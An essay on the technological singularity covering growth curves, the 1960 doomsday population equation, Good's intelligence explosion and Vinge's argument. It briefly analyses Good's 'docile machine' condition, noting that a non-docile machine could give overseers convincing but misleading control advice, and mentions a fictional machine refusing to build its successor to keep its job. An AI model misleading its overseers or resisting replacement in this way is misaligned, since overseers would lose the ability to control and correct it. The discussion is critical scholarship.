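# The technological singularity and the claim that life after about 2025 cannot be imagined

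## What the singularity claim says, and why it was dated to the 2020s

The technological singularity is a predicted period when technological change becomes so fast or so deep that it transforms human life. In most versions, this happens because people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. The machine takes over invention, and the pace of invention no longer depends on human brains. The name comes from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recorded in 1958. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil's singularity as a change after which present-day society will be as remote as Ice Age societies are now.

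A stronger form of the hypothesis adds the claim that nobody living before the change can conceive of life after it. Several writers placed the change in or near the 2020s.

### Three claims under one name

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes a singularity hypothesis as the claim that growth in some quantity will accelerate and lead to a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad focuses on the intelligence of artificial agents. Other writers have used computing power, economic output or population.

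Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term and noted that many writers mix several of them. Most of the literature falls into three groups. Some writers mean accelerating change, the claim that the rate of technological change itself rises over time. Others mean an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design better ones at a rising pace. The rest mean a prediction horizon, a point in the future beyond which, they hold, nobody can foresee anything useful. Behind these groups stand three simpler claims:

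- Change will be very fast.
- Superintelligence will exist, that is, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.
- Nobody living beforehand can foresee what follows.

Writers often assert all three claims together, but any of them could be true without the others. Cheap automated factories could double the world's output every year even if no machine were cleverer than a good engineer. Superintelligence could also arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level. Observers hardly notice the rise until it crosses the narrow range of human ability, when it seems sudden. The future can also be hard to foresee without either acceleration or superintelligence, since wars and financial crashes surprise people even when technology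 is changing slowly.

Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the rest. A chart of ever faster computer chips supports the claim about speed, but it supports the other two only with further argument. Yudkowsky went further in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing that the mild versions of these ideas support one another, while the strong versions tend to conflict.

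### Unpredictable and inconceivable

The claim about foresight can mean that the future is unpredictable or, more strongly, that it is inconceivable. A future is unpredictable when people can list the possibilities but cannot say which one will occur, just as a gambler knows every pocket on a roulette wheel but not where the ball will land. It is inconceivable when people cannot even list the possibilities.

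The American historian Henry Adams described something closer to the inconceivable in an essay dated January 1909, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He imagined an ape considering its own future development. The ape might have hoped to swim like a fish and soar like a bird, Adams wrote, but it "could have felt no conscious wish to become a mathematician". However carefully the ape weighed the futures it could imagine, mathematics would not have been among them.

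People who face an unpredictable future can assign probabilities to the outcomes, insure against the bad ones and check afterwards how good the probabilities were. If the future is inconceivable, they can at most set aside some probability for "something nobody has thought of", which gives little guidance on how to prepare. Believing in such a future can also change behaviour. According to an essay from the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking, the prospect of a singularity has people speaking of the near future in months instead of years.

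Inconceivability also comes in degrees. A person may be able to name broad outcomes, such as extinction or great wealth, and still be unable to picture an ordinary day under either. Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that science-fiction authors felt "an opaque wall across the future", but he also discussed human extinction and a world where superior minds treat people as people treat animals. Two years later he told *Wired* magazine that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point" (the interview is in Elon University's database of predictions). Taken literally, that rules out the scenarios in his own paper. Both texts can be read as saying that people can partly foresee the outline of the future but not its details.

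### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Claims about speed usually rest on a growth curve. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time is fixed and it never reaches infinity. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

An exponential quantity that starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year obeys dA/dt = 0.02 A, so A = e^(0.02t). It doubles about every 35 years and reaches about 2.7 after 50 years. A hyperbolic quantity with the same starting value and initial growth rate obeys dA/dt = 0.02 A². Its growth rate is 0.02 A, or 2% a year when A is 1, 4% when A is 2, and 20% when A is 10.

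The second equation is easiest to solve using the reciprocal, 1/A. Its rate of change is −(dA/dt)/A², which equals −0.02. So 1/A starts at 1, falls by 0.02 every year, and reaches zero in year 50. Taking the reciprocal again gives A = 1/(1 − 0.02t), which becomes infinite at year 50.

| Year | Exponential quantity | Hyperbolic quantity | Growth rate of the hyperbolic quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2% a year |
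| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 3.3% |
| 30 | 1.82 | 2.50 | 5% |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 10% |
| 45 | 2.46 | 10.0 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.0 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

The hyperbolic quantity takes 25 years to go from 1 to 2, then 12.5 years to reach 4, then 6.25 years to reach 8. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into 50 years. In the first decade, however, the hyperbolic and exponential curves differ by only about 2%, which is less than the likely error in most long-run historical statistics. People living through the early part of hyperbolic growth could easily mistake it for exponential growth, or the reverse.

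Sandberg puts both cases into one equation, dX/dt = gX^φ, where φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more. Growth is exponential if φ equals 1, but if φ is even slightly greater, X becomes infinite at a finite date. For a quantity that starts at 1, that date is 1/(g(φ − 1)). With g at 0.02, an exponent of 2 gives year 50 and an exponent of 1.1 gives year 500, so dating a singularity from a fitted curve requires a fairly precise estimate of φ.

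The standard reason to expect φ above 1 is that population and technology can increase each other. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960* illustrates this with an island whose coconuts can feed 100 people. Better tree farming raises the limit to 200, and fishing raises it into the thousands, so population growth depends on invention. If a larger population also contains more inventors, population growth in turn leads to more invention. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg sets out, technology grows in proportion to both the population and the existing stock of technology, while limited food keeps everyone at subsistence. Together, these assumptions make population growth proportional to the square of population, the same form as the hyperbolic example above.

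No population becomes infinite, and few if any proponents think that progress will. Some people dismiss the singularity on this ground. Sandberg replies that a formula can fit the data well for a long time and then stop applying, and that a predicted infinity may signal an abrupt change in how the system works. The change could equally be a slowdown. On an S-curve, growth is roughly exponential at first and then levels off at a limit, and the early data do not show where that limit is.

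An exponential curve also looks the same from every point on it, with a gentle slope behind and a steep one ahead, so no year on it is special. To get a date from the curve, a forecaster has to add a threshold from outside, such as the moment when a computer matches the processing power of a human brain.

### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* quotes MathWorld's description of it as a point where the function "blows up or becomes degenerate". For example, the curve 1/(1 − 0.02t) has a singularity at t = 50. In physics, a singularity is a place where a theory's equations give infinite values. General relativity gives infinite curvature at the centre of a black hole, and most physicists take this as a sign that the theory fails there. The event horizon is a boundary around the singularity,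 and no light or other signal from inside it can reach an outside observer. Popular accounts often confuse the two, and *QuickStudy* applies "singularity" to the horizon.

In his tribute to von Neumann, Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating progress, which seemed to the two men to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. In complex analysis, a branch of mathematics, an essential singularity is a point where a function has no limit, finite or infinite, and near which it takes almost every value infinitely often. Both men knew the technical term, but it is hard to tell from one sentence whether Ulam had it in mind.

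Vinge turned to physics for the image. His January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole and predicted that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

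The metaphor takes the breakdown of a model from the singularity and the blocked view from the event horizon, and mostly drops the infinity. These two ideas support different conclusions. When general relativity breaks down at the centre of a black hole, physicists look for a better theory rather than infer that no theory could describe what happens there. Similarly, if a growth curve failed in some future year, it would no longer be a guide, but other ways of reasoning about that year might still work. The stronger claim, that nobody can know anything about that year, requires a horizon that blocks the view, and a growth curve alone does not establish that there is one.

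### Why the mid-2020s

Several largely unrelated calculations gave similar dates. The most influential compared computers with brains. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years of 1993, based on the steady improvement of hardware, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

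Such dates cluster because, when computing power grows exponentially, even very different estimates of the brain's power give dates only decades apart. *The Coming Technological Singularity* reports on a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain. Others thought the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the smaller gap closes in 15 years and the larger one in 50. Estimates that differ by a factor of ten million thus give the years 2007 and 2042, with a midpoint in the mid-2020s. The calculation covers only hardware, and it assumes that the doubling continues and that someone works out how to program the machine.

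In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues arrived at almost the same date by a different method. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population, and it gave an infinite value in 2026.

In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues that forecasters tend to place great changes within their own lifetimes. He suspects they do this because they find the world after their death hard to imagine, but admits that he had not checked many other predictions for the pattern.

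Henry Adams gave the year 2025 much earlier, in the 1909 essay in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, as a date well beyond his own lifetime. He divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's. The mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase after it would last about seventeen and a half years and a final "ethereal" phase about four, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams added that if the mechanical phase ran a hundred years longer, the last phase would end in about 2025. He did not show his calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. A 400-year mechanical phase would end in 2000, the electric phase would last 20 years, and the ethereal phase would last about 4.5, ending in the middle of 2024.

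The date has no value as a forecast because the rule gives different results in different units of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so the electric phase would last five years. Measured in centuries, the same phase would last about 173 years.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) count Adams among the forerunners of the singularity idea and read him as predicting that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. But Adams used that phrase for the twentieth century as a whole, in a separate calculation about the speed of thought. He could not predict what would follow the limit, but he could imagine two broad possibilities, a long stationary period or, if people gained control of cosmic forces, consequences "as surprising as the change of water to vapor".

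The idea that the future cannot be imagined comes from other writers, who attached no such date to it. In a definition on Nanotechnology Now's *Singularity* page, Sandberg describes a point or short period of acceleration so great that "nothing beyond that time can reliably be conceived". The Transhuman Page's *The Singularity* similarly describes a time of change so fast that "we cannot even imagine what will happen". The astronomer Gerald Hawkins came closer to combining this idea with a date in his 1983 book *Mindsteps to the Cosmos*. He fitted an equation to the shrinking intervals between great changes of world view, put the next change in 2021, and warned that people might then have to deal with things that were inconceivable when he wrote.

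The claim that nobody can imagine life after about 2025 therefore has no clear author. It attaches a date to the prediction horizon, taking its wording from one group of writers and the date from another. The claim is that by about 2025 technology will have changed human life so much that people living earlier could not have thought of the result even as a possibility, however long they tried.

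## 1958 to 1965: infinite population by 2026 and Good's intelligence explosion

### Von Neumann's remark

In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) described his conversation with von Neumann about accelerating progress and an "essential singularity" in a single sentence. The sentence appears among memories of his friend's talk and character, just after a passage on von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science. Ulam did not record which technologies they had in mind, how soon they expected the singularity, or which of them used that word.

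Ulam also did not mention machines more intelligent than people, although elsewhere in the tribute he describes von Neumann's late work on computers, the theory of automata and the nervous system. The remark is evidence that two leading mathematicians talked about accelerating change in the 1950s or earlier, but not that either expected an intelligence explosion. Vinge nevertheless quoted it in 1993 as an early glimpse of the transition he expected superhuman machines to bring.

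The exact wording may not deserve much weight either. Von Neumann died in February 1957. In a letter of 30 December 1957, Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. Von Neumann's record as a forecaster was also mixed. Ulam found most of his guesses about the events leading to the Second World War "amazingly correct", but after the war von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, and none did.

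### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, *Science* published *Doomsday*, in which Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) asked what happens to a population whose members can communicate. Under their equation for accelerating growth, the population would become infinite in 2026. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois.

They started from productivity, their term for annual births per head minus annual deaths per head. If productivity is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume it falls as the population grows, since crowded animals compete for food and are easier prey. This produces an S-curve, which fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

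Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people may behave differently from animals that cannot coordinate. Such animals are playing a game in which one's gain is nearly always another's loss. People who communicate can form coalitions, and if the coalitions grow to include everyone, the whole population acts like one player in a game against nature. Extra members can then make the coalition better at avoiding hazards and improving living conditions, so on this view productivity should rise with numbers. Von Foerster's group cited as evidence the long growth of social organization, the rise of cities and the then-recent spread of mass communication.

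They wrote productivity as a = a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. A population grows by aN a year, so

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

When k is 1, growth is proportional to the square of the population, as in the hyperbolic example worked through earlier, and taking the reciprocal solves the equation in the same way. For other values of k, the quantity N^(−1/k) falls by a fixed amount each year and reaches zero at some date t₀. The population is then

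N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K is another constant. It becomes infinite at t₀, which the authors named "doomsday".

To find the three constants they collected 24 estimates of world population, covering the time from Christ to 1958, and threw out any that seemed to be copies of one another. A least-squares fit, which picks the constants that make the squared errors as small as possible, gave these values:

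- t₀ = 2026.87, with a margin of 5.5 years either way
- K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, with a margin of 0.14 × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990, with a margin of 0.009

The estimates differed from the curve by a root mean square of about 7%. With k so close to 1, productivity is almost exactly proportional to population, so a world with twice as many people grows at twice the percentage rate. The data favoured a strong dependence of productivity on population, though the paper had tentatively assumed a weak one.

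The decimal date 2026.87 falls on 14 November, but the second decimal place covers three or four days, so it also fits Friday the 13th, the date in the paper's title. The margin of error runs from May 2021 to May 2032, so the fit could not single out a day. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the date was chosen as a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

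The constant K is the population one year before doomsday, when t₀ − t equals 1, so the formula gives 179 billion people for November 2025. For the day before doomsday it gives about 62 trillion. On the land area that von Foerster and colleagues used, 52.7 million square miles, each person would then have a little over two square metres. This crowding explains their best-known line, that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death".

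To show how far the extrapolation could be trusted, they calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula, with the population figures of his time, to date doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They added that their own forecast went only 4% beyond the last observation. The 4% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it compares the 69 years from 1958 to 2027 with nearly two thousand years of data. Over those 69 years, the extrapolated population rose from about three billion to infinity.

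Run backwards, the formula gives 200,000 people a million years ago and a single person about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. The paper reported both results with some amusement and conceded that the assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back. The formula therefore fails for the distant past, and it was bound to fail at some later date too.

The paper's subtitle makes doomsday depend on population growing as it had for two thousand years. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not believe that people would multiply to infinity in 66 years and used the equation to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth would bring. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. It would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960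 level, or a little over two children per family.

### Why the fit held and then failed

The table gives the formula's values for the start of each of six years, next to the actual population in billions. The actual figure for 2000 comes from the blog How to Save the World, and the others come from Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021), a religious environmental group. The last two columns show the average yearly growth since the year in the row above.

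| Year | Formula | Actual | Actual compared with formula | Growth in formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 7% higher | | |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4.0 | 14% higher | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.0 | 7% higher | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 | 11% lower | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 | 40% lower | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.7 | 71% lower | 9.2% | 1.1% |

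World population was above the doomsday curve for about thirty years. In *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, the demographer Keyfitz (1977) estimated that it passed four billion around 1976, slightly later than the table does, but even for that year the formula gave only 3.7 billion. *Science* returned to the subject more than once. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

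Umpleby's title was correct, since world population had reached five billion and the formula had predicted about 4.7 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), notes that the equation was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s.

The formula's growth rate keeps rising, because it is close to one divided by the number of years left until 2026. It was 1.5% a year in 1960 and had to reach 3% by the mid-1990s. Actual growth was already about 2% a year in the 1960s, so the population built up a lead over the formula. Growth then slowed, and between 1974 and 1987 it was below the formula's rate. The population was still ahead in 1987 only because of that earlier lead.

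In 1987, the equation appeared to work well when judged by population totals, but the assumption behind it, that more people means faster growth, was visibly failing. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, also cited by UA.News, places the peak in the growth rate in the early 1960s, so the acceleration that the 1960 paper described ended within a few years of its publication.

Accounts differ slightly about when actual population fell behind the formula. UA.News puts it at around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead at the halfway point in 1994. A straight line between the actual figures for 1987 and 2000 crosses the formula's curve during 1993. The actual and predicted totals were so close then that small differences between population estimates could move the crossing by a year or more.

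After that the gap widened quickly because births had fallen. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). That is almost exactly the cut von Foerster and colleagues wanted from their peoplo-stat, and no world authority had to impose it.

Their model did not allow for this. They combined births and deaths in one number and assumed that better living conditions would raise it. Better conditions do reduce deaths, and for a long time this was the larger effect. But as countries grew richer and women gained access to education and contraception, couples also chose to have fewer children. The larger coalition kept improving living conditions, but this no longer led to more people.

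### A broken loop

In *1960*, an essay on Slate Star Codex Abridged, Scott Alexander attributes the failure to a broken feedback loop. Population and invention had each increased the other, as in the island example and Kremer's model. Around 1960, new ideas stopped leading to more people because societies used their new wealth for things other than larger families. In his account, the singularity had been on course until falling birth rates cancelled it. He calls parts of the essay very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

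The early-1960s peak in the growth rate supports this reading, which also explains why growth could become steady without a food shortage or an end to invention. The claim that a singularity had been on course is weaker, because the historical estimates are rough and a curve that fits them is little evidence of how the process would have behaved near the infinite value. Something other than people might also be able to close Alexander's loop again, and later models of AI research put machines in the place of the missing inventors.

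A similar curve for world economic output reaches infinity even earlier. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* presents this curve for the years 1 to 1973, with output rising as the inverse square of the time left before it becomes infinite. The curve accounts for 99.86% of the variation in the data, but it wrongly predicts infinite output on 23 July 2005.

### Yakovenko's new date

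In 2025 the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single hyperbola fits the whole record. Until about 3000 BCE, the population grew slowly and roughly exponentially, taking some 2,800 years to grow by a factor of 2.7. Growth then sped up gradually along a curve that would have become infinite in 3130. Around 1700 it switched to a much faster hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2030.

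Yakovenko read the date off a graph of 1/N, where N is the world population. When growth is hyperbolic, 1/N falls to zero in a straight line. The line becomes about four times steeper near 1693. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and cites as support the nearly linear relation between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000.

This undercuts the 1960 paper's claim that the same law had held since the time of Christ. A forecaster in 1600 who had correctly identified the trend would have put the singularity more than a thousand years after the date given by the later curve. The trend changed when the energy supply changed, and nothing in the earlier numbers showed that it would.

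Since an infinite population is impossible, Yakovenko adds a term that keeps 1/N above zero. Near the end his formula is

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + τ²)

with C equal to 263 billion person-years and τ equal to 32 years. When 2030 is far away, τ hardly matters and the curve is a hyperbola. In 2030 the first term under the root vanishes and N reaches its greatest value, C/τ, or about 8.23 billion people. The population then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062.

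There are good reasons to doubt this forecast. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s, half a century later. TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026* gives the 2026 world population as about 8.3 billion, already above Yakovenko's maximum. That comparison is not quite fair, because he used World Bank figures, which run slightly below those of the United Nations. The symmetrical fall is harder to defend. It comes from the shape of the formula, which he borrowed from quantum physics, and would require deaths to exceed births by about 75 million a year on average for 32 years. Yakovenko allows that the peak may come a decade or two later.

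The fit is also looser than it looks on his graphs. Before the correction, his hyperbola gives about 3.5 billion people for 1960 and 8.5 billion for 2000. The actual figures were 3.0 and 6.1 billion. The gap in 2000 looks small on a graph of 1/N because the reciprocals of large numbers all lie close to zero. Yakovenko dates the end of hyperbolic growth to about 2000 and Alexander dates it to about 1960, but they may still agree about the facts, since the growth rate began to fall in the 1960s and the effect took decades to become obvious on a graph of 1/N.

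An earlier attempt shows that the data only loosely determine the date. Yakovenko recounts that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 on figures up to 2000, and each date could fit with a slightly different exponent (0.88, 1.01 or 1.14). Yakovenko prefers 2030 because only that date works with his correction for the years after 2000, so the date depends on the form of the correction.

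Yakovenko also argues that growth had to stop accelerating once its "growth time" approached the length of a human life. The growth time is one divided by the current growth rate, which is how long the population would take to grow by a factor of 2.7 at that rate. In hyperbolic growth, it equals the number of years left before the singularity. On his curve, the growth time reaches a minimum of 64 years in 1998. But the population actually grew by about 2% a year in the 1960s, which corresponds to a growth time of roughly 49 years, so his minimum is too high and comes too late. The general point is more plausible, since people take years to grow up and technology has not shortened that time.

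The date in the paper's title, 13 November 2026, arrived with population growth well below its 1960s rate. UA.News made the common mistake of describing the failed model as exponential. An exponential curve keeps growing but does not reach infinity on any date, so it could not have predicted a doomsday.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a feedback loop that does not depend on births. He presented the idea in talks in 1962 and 1963 and published it in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition excludes a program that beats every chess player but cannot write a letter. It also excludes a machine that equals the best human scientists without clearly exceeding them.

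The argument itself takes up about two sentences. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. By definition, it is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. The machine can therefore design machines better than those people can design, and so better than itself.
5. Its successors can do the same, which leads to an "intelligence explosion" and leaves human intelligence far behind.

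Good based his claim that people can build such a machine mostly on a comparison with the brain. He estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and he expected computers to switch perhaps a million times faster than neurons. The brain's advantage was that its parts all work at once. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably need a massively parallel structure too, in the form of a very large artificial neural network. Short-range radio links might connect its neurons.

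B. V. Bowden objected on British television in August 1962 that it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method" than to build a machine with a man's intelligence. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he thought that if engineers could build one, they could probably reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. If ultraintelligence instead cost a thousand times as much as human-level ability, Bowden's objection would regain much of its force.

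There is reason to think an ultraintelligent machine could design something better than itself. The first such machine is the best that human designers could make, so a much better designer, given the same task, ought to improve on it. This holds if human skill limited the first machine, but not if the limit was the materials, the cost of experiments or the laws of physics, since a better designer would face the same limit.

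The final step needs more than repeated improvement. Suppose the first machine has an intelligence of 1 on some scale, its successor reaches 1.5, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The sequence goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and never reaches 2, so there is no explosion even though every machine designs a better one, as the argument requires. Growth also depends on how long each design takes. If every machine is 10% better than the last and takes a year to design, growth is exponential. If the first design takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years.

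Good did not choose between these cases. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but gave no growth equation and no estimate of how long a generation would take. The philosopher David Chalmers later made the missing assumption an explicit premise. Good also concluded that human intelligence would be left far behind. That holds even if the series stops at the first machine, because his definition already places that machine far above any person.

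The loop could also fail if a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job, as in one science-fiction story. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by adding new equipment, until it had changed beyond recognition. That removes the conflict between a machine and its replacement, provided the machine does not mind changing so much.

### The docile machine

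Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He added that writers outside science fiction seldom made this point.

The condition makes the machine the source of the advice on how to control it. People would have no independent way to check the advice, since by definition the machine outthinks them. They would have to trust it before they had the means of control, and a machine that was not docile could give advice that sounded just as convincing. The condition also covers only the first machine. If later machines are all designed by other machines, as Good expected, the first would need to pass its docility on, and he did not discuss how. When he repeated the claim about the last invention in his conclusions, he left the condition out.

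Good's paper opens with the claim that the survival of humanity depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. He suggested that such a machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom another author had valued at no less than 100 billion pounds to the world. But Good also took the danger seriously, noting that the machine's value could be positive or negative, because it could give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make the human race redundant.

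### Good's forecast

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He expected close cooperation between people and computers to produce impressive results by about 1980 and so attract large grants. Nobody had built such a machine by the end of 2000. One miss is only weak evidence against a forecast of just over 50%, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster will be wrong on nearly half of such forecasts. But the miss does show that an argument about what follows from an ultraintelligent machine does not help date its arrival. Good based his date on his judgment of hardware and money, and the five steps would have been just as valid with a date in 2100.

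Good's description of the machine was more accurate than his predicted date. He expected a large artificial neural network that would learn from reinforcement, much as a child does, and would have high linguistic ability. The leading AI systems of the 2020s broadly fit this description, although they do not use the radio transmitters he suggested for connecting artificial neurons.

Good wrote that the explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way". This is closer to the strong singularity claim than anything in the 1960 population paper, which vividly described the end of its curve. Good also gave a reason why the change would be unimaginable, which a growth curve cannot do. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

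That is a good reason to doubt that anyone in 1965 could draw the later machines' circuits, but a weaker reason to think the resulting society unimaginable, because people can often foresee what a device will do without knowing how it works. Good himself imagined machines that people would fear, respect and perhaps love, and that would create social problems and might solve them. He also wondered whether machines would feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle obsolete ones.

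## 1983 to 1993: Vinge's argument that the future after superhuman intelligence cannot be known

Good mentioned only in passing that the intelligence explosion would be unimaginable. Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, came to this idea by failing to write a story, and he made it central to his argument.

In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* printed Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!", in which experimenters raise a chimpanzee to human intelligence. Vinge never wrote the natural sequel, about the first person to receive the same treatment, but he did try something similar. The editor John Campbell rejected that story with a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge law*, an entry on LessWrong, a community site about reasoning and AI, quotes Vinge's account of the episode. He wrote that he had extrapolated a technology in a straightforward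 way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" for this idea in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled reasoning that soon after machines matched people, the creative impetus would no longer come from people, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable".

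In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls his January 1983 *Omni* column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Besides drawing the comparison with a black hole, he wrote in the column that an author setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, so that the world would remain intelligible. His horizon therefore depended on when superhuman minds arrived, not on a fixed number of years. A writer could still picture a world five hundred years away if a war had held technology back, but could not picture one thirty years away if superhuman minds arrived first.

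### The argument of 1993

Vinge presented the full argument at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in March 1993. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Technology will soon create minds more intelligent than people.
2. Those minds will then drive progress in place of people.
3. They will test ideas much faster than people can, so progress will be much faster.
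4. Part of that progress will be the creation of still more intelligent minds, in less and less time.
5. The result will differ from the human past as much as people differ from the lower animals, so models based on that past must be discarded.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* lists four routes to a superhuman mind:

- Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
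- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between person and computer might become so close that the user would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge thought that enhancing human intelligence, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably much easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

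Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence. If each route had a 30% chance of success and the four were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76%. But he noted that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. In a 2003 comment, reprinted with the essay in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the biological route depends on it too, though indirectly. If all four succeeded or failed together, the chance would be only 30%. The true figure would lie between the two, since the routes also face separate obstacles.

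Vinge based his claim that progress would speed up on a comparison between human thought and natural selection. Animals adapt and make inventions, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Each variation is tried in the real world, and the failures die or leave fewer offspring. People can run the trial in their heads. An engineer, for example, can tell that a bridge design would fail before anyone builds it. Vinge estimated that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that minds able to run such mental trials at much higher speeds would bring another speedup of the same kind.

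Faster thought could matter so much because a mind can test a design against a model of the world, while natural selection has to test it in the world itself. But the model may be wrong, so an invention may still need physical tests, which faster thought doesn't shorten. Suppose an invention takes nine years of thought and one year of physical tests. A mind that thinks a million times faster finishes the thinking in under five minutes but still needs a year for the tests, so the whole project goes only about ten times faster. To gain more, the mind would have to find a way to use fewer tests.

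Like Good, Vinge gave no equation for the feedback. He called it an "exponential runaway", but growth would be faster than exponential if equal improvements arrived ever more quickly, as in the fastest version of Good's loop.

Speed alone does not make the future unknowable. People already invent far faster than natural selection does, and they understand much of what they invent. Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's by making superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The last step of his argument therefore depends on what superhuman minds would be like. He supported that step by comparing people with animals and by citing the difficulty he had been unable to overcome as a writer.

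### The window from 2005 to 2030

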